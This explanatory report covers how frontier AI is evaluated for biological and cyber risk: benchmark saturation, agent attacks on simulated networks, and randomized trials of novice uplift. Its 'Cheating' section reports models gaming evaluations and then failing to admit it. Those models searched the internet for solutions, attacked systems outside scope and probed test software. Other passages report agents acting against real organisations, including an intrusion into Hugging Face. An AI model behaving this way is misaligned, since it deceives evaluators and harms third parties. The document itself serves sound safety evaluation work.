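A benchmark is saturated when it no longer distinguishes the models that people want to compare. In a RAND study, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined saturation with item response theory. This method, used in educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, doesn't show which model is better. They found that many tasks are no longer informative. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks, which in theory are relevant to real-world risk, so an average score can hide the most important changes.

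Scores can saturate far below 100%. All 13 open-weight models in Reflection AI's comparison scored between 48.3% and 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, against an expert reference of 31%. The top five were within one percentage point of each other, equivalent to a single question on a 100-question test. The test still shows that these models know more than the typical expert who took it, but it gives little indication of which of the five would be most useful to an attacker.

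Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that all publicly described benchmarks of biological risk have saturated rapidly, including those designed to test practical laboratory skills. Writing harder questions requires specialists, and correct answers become difficult to establish once models outperform most of the people who could check them.

### Public and private question sets

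Li and colleagues published WMDP so that anyone could measure hazardous knowledge and test ways of removing it from a model. Because the benchmark is public, they left out the most sensitive topics, and developers can train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. A developer could also train a model to fail these questions but keep related knowledge that the test does not cover.

SecureBio keeps its three newer tests private, according to its *2025 in Review*. Developers get the Virology Capabilities Test through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.5, as quoted in TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*. Secrecy protects the tests from contamination and avoids an information hazard, since an attacker could use a collection of laboratory problems with expert-checked solutions as a study guide.

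Outsiders cannot check whether the answer key to SecureBio's test is right, or run the test on a model that SecureBio has not examined. When SecureBio updates the test, they cannot tell how much of a change in scores comes from the new questions. SecureBio publishes the scores of all the models it has tested on a public dashboard, where people can follow trends but cannot inspect the questions. Readers also have to trust an organisation that depends on developers for early access to models, although SecureBio says it kept control of its methods when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

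Reflection AI's results are a partial check by a second organisation. Reflection AI ran the questions on models that others can download and described its settings in detail, so any group with access to the questions could repeat the work. However, it was assessing its own product and had an interest in the outcome.

Companies' internal tests are even harder to assess. Epoch AI says outsiders know too little about the methods behind most of these tests to tell what the results measure, and it doubts that information hazards fully explain the secrecy. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) add in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that when companies rely on proprietary tests, third parties struggle to verify whether a model has crossed a company's own danger threshold.

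### From a score to a danger

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. Researchers could therefore use benchmarks to screen out models that failed basic questions and focus on the rest, provided that the models had answered the questions, had performed at their full ability, and had not merely been trained to fail that particular test. This reasoning still works for weak models, but it cannot show that a frontier model that outscores virologists is safe.

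A high score is less conclusive than a low one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model may know the separate facts but be unable to combine them into the steps needed to make a weapon. Multiple-response questions also make the task easier by supplying the statements. An attacker has to know what to ask and notice when the answer is wrong. The format can't fully explain the high scores, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on World-Class Biology, where it had to write the answers itself and the expert reference is 14%.

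Benchmarks may leave out the effect of the person using the model. In the year that o3 outscored 94% of virologists on a written test, novices with language models in the Active Site trial completed the three core laboratory tasks no more often than those without. The trial was small, but it does not support the idea that expert answers from a model make beginners competent in the laboratory. People also do not always get the answers a model could give. In Zhang and colleagues' study of novices, models working alone often outscored the people using them. An experienced biologist might close more of that gap, so a high score could matter more for misuse by experts than by novices.

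Another weakness is the mix of questions. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of how models handle dangerous biological requests, points out that most benchmarks do not separate knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe from dual-use research and harmless biology. Two models with the same total score may therefore differ in how much of the most dangerous knowledge they have, and a model's score may rise by ten points without the model learning anything an attacker needs.

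Anterola and colleagues used benchmark scores as one input to a stage-by-stage risk model, hoping to derive common thresholds from it. They reached provisional figures for cyberattacks, based largely on their own assumptions, but concluded that there was too little evidence to support any number for biological weapons.

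## Tests of AI agents on simulated attacks

A high score on a knowledge benchmark does not show that a model can carry out a whole attack. To test this, researchers give the model a goal and some tools and let it work by itself. The method suits cyberattacks because they take place almost entirely on computers, so researchers can build a simulated target, let an agent attack it, and have a program check whether the attack succeeded.

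Researchers can only partly test agents on simulated biological attacks, because an agent cannot do the laboratory work by hand. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of whether coding agents could re-create biological AI tools from limited information about them. If they can, developers gain less protection by restricting access to such tools. The test did not measure whether anyone could complete the laboratory work.

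### From a question to a goal

In the simplest agent tests, called capture-the-flag challenges, the agent looks for a hidden string of characters that it should be able to reach only by exploiting a weakness in the system. A cyber range is a larger test, a simulated network in which the agent has to move from one computer to the next. In both, the model acts through a scaffold, software that runs its commands and returns the results.

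Researchers also set a budget, usually in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An agent that reaches the limit fails, even if it was about to succeed.

A capture-the-flag challenge is normally scored pass or fail. On a cyber range, researchers can also count how many steps the agent completed, which distinguishes an agent that nearly finished from one that barely started. But the steps are not equally hard, and the count doesn't show why an agent stopped. The agent may have lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

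Researchers describe how hard a task is by estimating how long it would take a human expert. A "two-hour task" takes an expert two hours, regardless of how long the model takes.

### The Last Ones

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 computers in four subnetworks. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network, as though someone had already broken in. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that each attempt is limited to 100 million tokens, and that the agent learns whether it has finished but not how many steps it has completed.

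Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model finished 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. In May, AISI published results for a later saved version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

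By July, several models had finished the range. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and it finished in 1 of 10 attempts. CAISI (2026) reports that four closed models had already finished the range, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, and Kimi K3 reached step 17.

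| Model | Results published | Attempts finished | True success rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
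| Best closed model to date | July 2026 | 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |

### What ten attempts can show

The ranges in the table are 95% Wilson intervals, which suit small samples. The intervals for the two Mythos Preview checkpoints overlap widely. If the checkpoints were equally capable and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, chance would split the successes at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time, so these two results alone do not establish an improvement.

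The trend was the same on another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on the computers that run industrial equipment. The first checkpoint never completed the attack, while the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The first checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failures reveal little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

AISI would need about 42 attempts with each of the two checkpoints to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%. A full attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 costs roughly $85, so 84 attempts at that price would cost about $7,000. A newer model may cost more, and a single attempt can take many hours.

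McFadyen and colleagues count a model as capable of a task only if it solves the task at least twice, which excludes flukes. Kimi K3's single success on the range would not meet that standard, but one success might be enough for an attacker. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Attempts on a real network are unlikely to be independent, though, because an early failure may alert its defenders.

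### How fast the tasks are getting longer

Two or three ranges are too few to show a trend, so AISI uses a larger set of narrow tasks, each testing one or a few skills. It uses a model's successes and failures to estimate a time horizon, the human completion time of tasks at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

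The 4.7-month figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from METR's results on software tasks, so it is less likely to come from an error peculiar to AISI's own tasks.

The human times are less reliable because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. AISI can therefore use these tasks to show that the models' time horizons are long, but not to measure how long.

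### Budget and scaffolding

AISI obtained these figures with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Such limits keep tests affordable and comparable, and they used to have little effect on the results. AISI notes that older models soon stopped making progress, so a larger budget mostly added expense. Newer models keep track of long tasks better and recover from more of their mistakes.

In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token limit to 50 million increased the estimated time horizon of the most capable models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation because it exceeds the length of the longest task. The trend for models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper with the higher limit. Steepening a trend by that much would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about three. The measured speed of progress therefore depends partly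 on how many tokens the researchers allow.

No model AISI tested finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every attempt at 10 million, all the models would have scored zero for completion, and Mythos Preview would have looked no better than its predecessors on that measure.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve instead of a single score:

S(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ × 1[κᵢ ≤ t]

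N is the number of attempts. On a pass-or-fail task, sᵢ is 1 if attempt i succeeded and 0 if it didn't, and κᵢ is the number of tokens the attempt had used when it succeeded. The term in brackets is 1 if that number is no more than t. S(t) is then the share of attempts that would have succeeded with a budget of t tokens. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the final score is a lower bound. On The Last Ones, the curves for three of the five models examined were still rising at 100 million tokens.

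The high end of the curve indicates what a well-funded group could do, and the low end what someone with little money could do. As tokens get cheaper, more people can afford to reach the results at the high end.

Extra budget helps most when an agent can check its own work. This is often possible in hacking, where an attempt either gains access or fails. In the same study, extra budget made almost no difference on a set of medical questions.

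A model's score also depends on the scaffold, so two groups using different scaffolds can report different scores for the same model. In the scaffold used by McFadyen and colleagues, the model replaces the earlier part of its work with a summary when the full record is too long to read at once, which lets it continue. AISI measures time horizons with a fairly simple scaffold, so its results probably understate what the models could do with a better one.

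### Benchmarks built on real software

AISI's tests are private, but outsiders can run ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It consists of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and its score reflects how far it gets.

In the joint assessment of July 2026, the leading American models averaged 76.2%, and the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 scored 32.2% and 24.4%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models reached the last stage, running code of their choice on the target, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 never reached it. OpenAI rates its later model GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cyber risk. That model has a perfect score, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks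 Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, so the benchmark can no longer measure improvement in the strongest models.

Outsiders can reproduce the open-weight models' scores more easily than those of the closed models, which the two institutes tested with safeguards switched off.

ExploitBench also gives the model the flaw's location. FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges from the security company Irregular, uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws, so the agent may have to find a flaw itself. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 challenges and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest category.

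Irregular labeled the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the labels did not match the models' results. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. Astra also did better on Hard challenges (39%) than on Medium ones (30%). Solving a Hard challenge is therefore poor evidence that a model has reached a higher level of skill, though the rise in the total is large. Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, so the evaluation is not fully independent.

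### Networks without defenders

The Last Ones is easier than a real attack on a well-run company. Nobody defends the network, the agent faces no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers left a route for it to find. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had gained access, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

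Anterola and colleagues nevertheless treat the range as the best public proxy for the ability to carry out a long attack. They account for the break-in separately because the range begins after it. If an attacker gets into one in five companies and the model completes 60% of attacks from there, 12% of all attempts succeed.

Researchers have begun to add defenders to simulated attacks. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes a set-up in which a second agent defends the network, while the attacking agent receives an entry point but no map. AISI has instead built a harder network, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack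 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the numbers as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as 76%, but they are enough to show a difference from GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only five attempts, chance would almost never produce such a split.

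Much of this difference would not have shown up on the older range, The Last Ones. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completes it, according to The Decoder's reading of AISI's chart in *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, so a better model has little room to score higher.

Zero Energy also has weaknesses, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several. The network had automated protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. AISI had switched off one group of Windows protections for technical reasons. The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks today. A set-up error also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be inaccessible at the start.

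AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable as a description of the models' ability, since a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance might have helped. The models also had no internet access. AISI had tightened internet access after agents in an earlier test acted against real people and organisations, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. The restriction makes testing safer but removes a tool that an attacker would have.

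However, the results could overestimate success against a real company, because the models had a head start and nobody tried to stop them. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could escape a capable security team. Irregular found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets. On Irregular's evasion tasks, which are probably the most relevant to an alert defender, average success barely rose, from 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 52% for Astra.

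### Cheating

An agent may reach its goal in a way the researchers did not intend. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal by going outside the task's scope or breaking its rules. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, or probed the test software for the answer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 cheated on a much larger scale.

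Every model AISI examined for this behaviour tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI used another language model to find the attempts and regards the rates as lower bounds because that model may have missed some.

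Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. AISI therefore has people read the records of its published capability tests, and to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated successfully in the results it reports. Asking the models cannot replace this slow review, because they did not reliably admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning did not always mention the cheating either.

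Cheating is more difficult to define on harder ranges. The Last Ones has an intended route, so a reviewer can see when an agent leaves it. An unexpected solution to Zero Energy, which has no intended route, may be what the researchers hoped to observe. The Astra models gained an unintended advantage by using the opening left by AISI's set-up error, but real attackers exploit such errors too.

### What defenders gain

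A company can have an agent attack its own network, then fix the problems the agent finds. AISI tried this on its research platform with several frontier models, and each found problems worth fixing. Many organisations could afford this. A successful run on Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra cost a median of $168 and took a median of 15.4 hours.

Defenders have some advantages with these models. They can give the agent full access and documentation, let it fail as often as necessary, and ignore the alarms it sets off. They can also start before the ability spreads. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones about three months after AISI announced the first model to do so. In the meantime, organisations with access to the best closed models could look for weaknesses in their own systems.

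A defender has to find flaws and fix them, while an attacker may need only one that remains. GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices during Irregular's tests. Irregular is reporting them to those responsible for the products and has withheld the technical details because some of the flaws may still be present in systems people are using.

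## Controlled trials of biological uplift

An AI agent can attack a simulated network by itself, but it cannot handle cells or pipettes, so researchers have to watch people attempt laboratory work to find out whether a model makes it easier. In a randomized controlled trial, they randomly assign people to work with or without a model and compare the results. The difference between the groups is a direct estimate of uplift.

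In controlled trials, AI models have helped novices more at a computer than in the laboratory. Novices with access to models answered biology questions at a computer several times as accurately as novices without access. In the largest laboratory trial, novices with access completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than those without.

### How a trial isolates the model's effect

If volunteers chose whether to use a model, the most motivated might choose it and do better because of their motivation. Random assignment spreads talent, motivation and earlier training across the groups. Some imbalance remains by chance, but it tends to shrink as the groups get larger.

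The choice of participants limits what the result can show. The Active Site trial of 2025 recruited 153 adults around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). About 81% were undergraduates, and half were in fields related to biology. They were beginners in the laboratory, but they probably understood more of what they read than an average member of the public would.

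The control group needs every ordinary tool except an AI model, or the trial will partly measure the benefit of internet access. Active Site's control group could use search engines, textbooks, scientific papers and videos. Its members could read discussion forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask an expert. Firewalls blocked chatbots and the AI summaries that appear above search results.

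*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations, lists secret use of models by the control group among the main threats to such trials. Such use makes the two groups more alike, which hides uplift. In Active Site's exit survey, 4 of the 76 control participants admitted to occasional use of AI tools for study. Excluding them changed none of the conclusions, though the count depends on honest answers.

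Participants always know whether they have a model, but the people who judge their work don't have to know. In Active Site's trial, participants labelled their samples with secret codes. Two couriers who had no part in the grading collected the samples and mixed the two groups' samples together. Staff then measured them against numerical criteria, such as the share of cells still alive.

Researchers also pre-register a trial, which means recording in advance what they will measure and how they will analyse it. Otherwise they could look at the results and report the most striking comparison. Suppose models made no difference and a team compared the groups on five independent tasks, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm on each. The team would have a 23% chance of at least one false alarm.

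Hong and colleagues cut the amount of virus required for a successful sample to a fifth of the original figure because they had given participants too little DNA to make the original target realistic. They also replaced the planned statistical test with one that suits small counts. They made both changes before learning who had used a model, so they could not have chosen them to favour either group.

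### Eight weeks in the laboratory

The participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before the researchers divided them into groups. The 77 people in the model group could use the internet and current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that would normally block some answers. The other 76 could use only the internet.

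Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The first task was to measure small volumes of liquid accurately with a pipette. Three core tasks followed, which together represent the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The last task was to measure a quantity of RNA. For safety, Hong and colleagues kept the tasks biologically unconnected, so no participant carried a single project from start to finish.

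Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks, and five of the 76 without them did.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and language models | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.06 |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 0.19 |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 0.29 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.76 |

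The P value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to models if models made no difference. No row meets the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. These figures count everyone the researchers assigned to a group, and treat the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures.

Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of the model group succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of the internet group (P = 0.025). Excluding people after random assignment can unbalance the groups, but here they lost almost equal numbers, 13 and 12. A larger concern is that Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, so a single result with this P value is only moderate evidence.

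The model group also succeeded at cell culture sooner. Half had done so by day 31, compared with day 45 for the internet group, and the successful participants typically needed three attempts instead of four. This speedup could matter more outside the trial, where people may have less reason to persist. Active Site paid participants by the hour, plus a bonus for finishing, and they attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average. Righetti's estimates suggest that most would-be attackers give up within months, so a model that saves two weeks might help some of them succeed before they quit.

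Hong and colleagues then divided the later tasks into 22 steps and found the model group ahead at 21 of them. This count is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reaches a late step has normally passed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries through. Their statistical analysis, which accounts for this, gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that models helped people get further. The markers of progress were also imperfect. In the model group, 18% met the final criterion for virus production, but only 13% met the supposedly easier intermediate one, which the researchers had not lowered.

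### Pooling the tasks

Only nine people succeeded at the core sequence, so one more or one fewer would noticeably change the comparison. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible effects and a probability for each. The model accounts for differences in task difficulty and in people's skill.

Models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by an estimated 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that they raise the success rate at all is 85.5%, which leaves about a one in seven chance that they have no effect or lower it.

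For the core sequence, the same method gives a ratio of 1.32, although the raw counts give 0.79. The ratios differ because the method also uses the other results, in which the model group mostly did better. That is reasonable if a model that helps with one laboratory task tends to help with others, but the cloning result gives reason to doubt this. The researchers also chose this analysis only after seeing how few people finished.

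The trial was fairly independent of the model developers, but not completely. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, helped fund it and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Staff at several AI companies helped with design and operations. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the analysis code is public.

### What the trial could have detected

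Based on pilot work, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core sequence. About 75 people per group would have given the trial 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The pilot estimate of the internet group's success at cell culture, 53%, was almost exactly right, but the estimate for cloning, 58.5%, was over three times the actual rate.

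The smallest rise that a trial can reliably detect follows approximately from this formula:

p₁ − p₀ = (zα + zβ) × √[(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)) / n]

Here p₀ is the success rate without models, p₁ is the rate with them, and n is the number of people in each group. For a test that looks only for improvement, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, zα is 1.645. For 80% power, zβ is 0.842. With 76 people per group and a baseline of 6.6%, the two sides are equal when p₁ is about 20%, because 2.487 × 0.054 is 0.134, or 13.4 percentage points. The trial was therefore likely to detect only a rise of about threefold or more. Detecting a doubling with the same power would take about 250 people in each group.

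Once a trial has results, its confidence interval is a better guide than its power to what they rule out. For the core sequence, the interval runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with models to 6.9 points better. This excludes the 10-point rise that Righetti proposed as the danger threshold for a trial of this sort. But his threshold is for science and engineering graduates who work with influenza for three months, so the result does not show how his proposed trial would turn out.

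Whether the Active Site trial was too small depends on how large an effect would be worrying. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They ask for at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of concern, and give a fivefold increase as an example. The trial was large enough by that example, since it would have detected a fivefold increase, to a 33% success rate, about 99% of the time, but it was far too small if even a doubling is a concern.

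*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter significance level for new causal claims, 0.005 rather than the usual 0.05, to limit false alarms. In a one-sided test in the Active Site trial, that level would raise the smallest reliably detectable success rate from 20% to about 26%. The stricter level suits a scientist who wants to claim that models help novices, but it is a poor rule for deciding whether a model is safe to release, because a trial could easily miss a dangerous improvement.

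Vaccaro and colleagues offer a better rule for that decision. Researchers would fix in advance the largest effect they consider tolerable and test whether the true effect lies below it, instead of reporting "no significant difference". The Active Site data would rule out a fivefold increase in completion from using models, but not a doubling.

### A pilot at Los Alamos

Before Active Site published its results, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had run a similar but much smaller trial. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Three of the five with the model completed the three-day task on the first attempt, compared with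 one of the five without it.

If the model made no difference, a result at least this favourable would occur by chance 26% of the time. After a second attempt, the successes rose to four with the model and two without it. The figure of two comes from the paper's day-by-day counts, but its summary gives three. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so the success rates do not show what novices can do alone.

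The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. In early trials, people using a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice repeatedly got instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. Using o1 seemed to solve this, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that studies of uplift should focus on how models help and where people fail, and should drop formal significance tests because people vary too much. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the opposite. Close observation can explain a failure, but a regulator also needs to know how many people would succeed, and only a large comparison can show that. The Active Site researchers recorded both kinds of data, which few groups could afford to do.

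The two laboratory trials also had opposite problems with difficulty. Romero-Severson and colleagues judged their task too easy, since the control group could mostly do it, and advised others to choose tasks that almost nobody completes without AI. Active Site's core sequence met that criterion, but it was so hard that almost nobody completed it with AI either. Splitting a task into parts that people can attempt separately partly avoids this problem, because someone who fails one part still yields information about the next.

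### Trials at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for AI training, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with or without access to AI models. The problems came from eight benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and the novices had up to 13 hours for the longest ones.

Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them, an increase of about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but the interval is for an odds ratio, which compares successes with failures and is larger than the ratio of the success rates. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while the experts scored 22.2%.

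Only part of this study was a randomized trial. The 47 novices with a background in science or engineering typically did one long task each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without models. The other ten, who included graduates in English and film, answered the questions from six of the eight benchmarks. They alternated between working with and without models, so the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. But people who know which condition comes next can save easier questions or more effort for it, and ten people is a small sample for a general claim about novices. Still, the difference is so large that these weaknesses probably don't explain all of it.

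Models did not help novices on one long virology task, where those with a model scored 53% and those without scored 58%. Both groups had received the paper the task was based on. This suggests that much of a model's value on the other tasks came from finding the right information, although the researchers had also mistakenly left out part of the instructions.

Amazon ran a larger study on one of its own models before release. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had 527 non-experts write plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Specialists rated the plans without knowing which ones a model had helped to write. One group used the model from the start, another never used it, and a crossover group wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with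 the model on the second. The main text describes balancing the groups by experience with language models, but does not state that participants were assigned at random.

The researchers found what they call material uplift only for radiological attacks, and none for biological ones. Uplift counted as material only if, on at least one measure, the model improved both new plans and revised plans by at least a tenth of the scale each, and both improvements remained significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. A real attacker would need only one of the two kinds of help, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections can hide real risks. No biological measure met this standard, but the model may have given some help that the rule did not count.

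In the comparison of revised plans, everyone who revised a plan used the model, so the plans could have improved just because of the second day's work. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the ratings are specialists' forecasts. Amazon reports that it added safeguards and that the altered model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested.

Earlier trials were smaller. In 2024 the research institute RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Gupta and colleagues report that the plans did not differ significantly in viability (P = 0.64). The models dated from the summer of 2023, and 15 teams were too few to detect anything but a very large effect. OpenAI's study that year also tested written work rather than laboratory skill. Anthropic later ran trials in which novices planned how to acquire a biological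 weapon. According to Zhang and colleagues, notable uplift in these trials contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4. Vaccaro and colleagues criticise company studies in general for small samples, missing control groups and methods that cannot be compared.

### Why the computer and laboratory results differ

Low statistical power is the simplest explanation, but it can explain only why Active Site's trial left a modest benefit uncertain, not why a large one failed to appear. If models had multiplied success in the laboratory by three and a half, as they did accuracy on the computer tasks, about 23% of the model group would have completed the core sequence. The trial had roughly a 90% chance of detecting an effect that large.

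Another explanation is that laboratory work depends on manual skill, which people learn by watching and practising. The evidence for this is mixed. Participants in both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. But if a lack of manual skill were the main obstacle, novices should have done badly at cell culture, which requires careful handling and a trained eye. Instead, it was the core task at which they did best and models seemed to help most.

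In the cloning task, the problem seems instead to have been wrong answers. Participants had to choose the right DNA fragments and reagents, and Hong and colleagues found from the chat records that models frequently suggested incorrect ones. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group but requested the correct materials at a similar rate. A wrong answer on a test loses one mark, but in a laboratory it does more harm because every later step depends on it.

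Novices also struggle to notice such errors. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with access to models were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% confident. An experienced biologist would probably catch more errors, which is one reason to expect different results from experts.

Users may also fail to get the best answers a model can give. On SecureBio's molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25%, even though the novices could have copied the exact question into the chat. In a laboratory, they would first have to work out what to ask. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of unhealthy cells might have produced better advice.

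Hong and colleagues checked whether people who used models more did better at cell culture, and found no clear relationship. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because people who are struggling may ask more questions, which would hide any benefit, and the number of words exchanged does not measure how good the questions were. The estimate was also too imprecise to rule out a strong effect. A test of non-verbal reasoning predicted success better. People who scored one standard deviation higher had 1.9 times the odds of succeeding, about the same advantage as access to models gave.

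The length of the trial may also have narrowed the gap. Half of the model group passed the pipetting test by the second day and half of the internet group by the third, but after eight weeks the pass rates differed by only four percentage points. People who can retry freely and see whether their cells are alive may eventually learn from videos what a model would have told them immediately.

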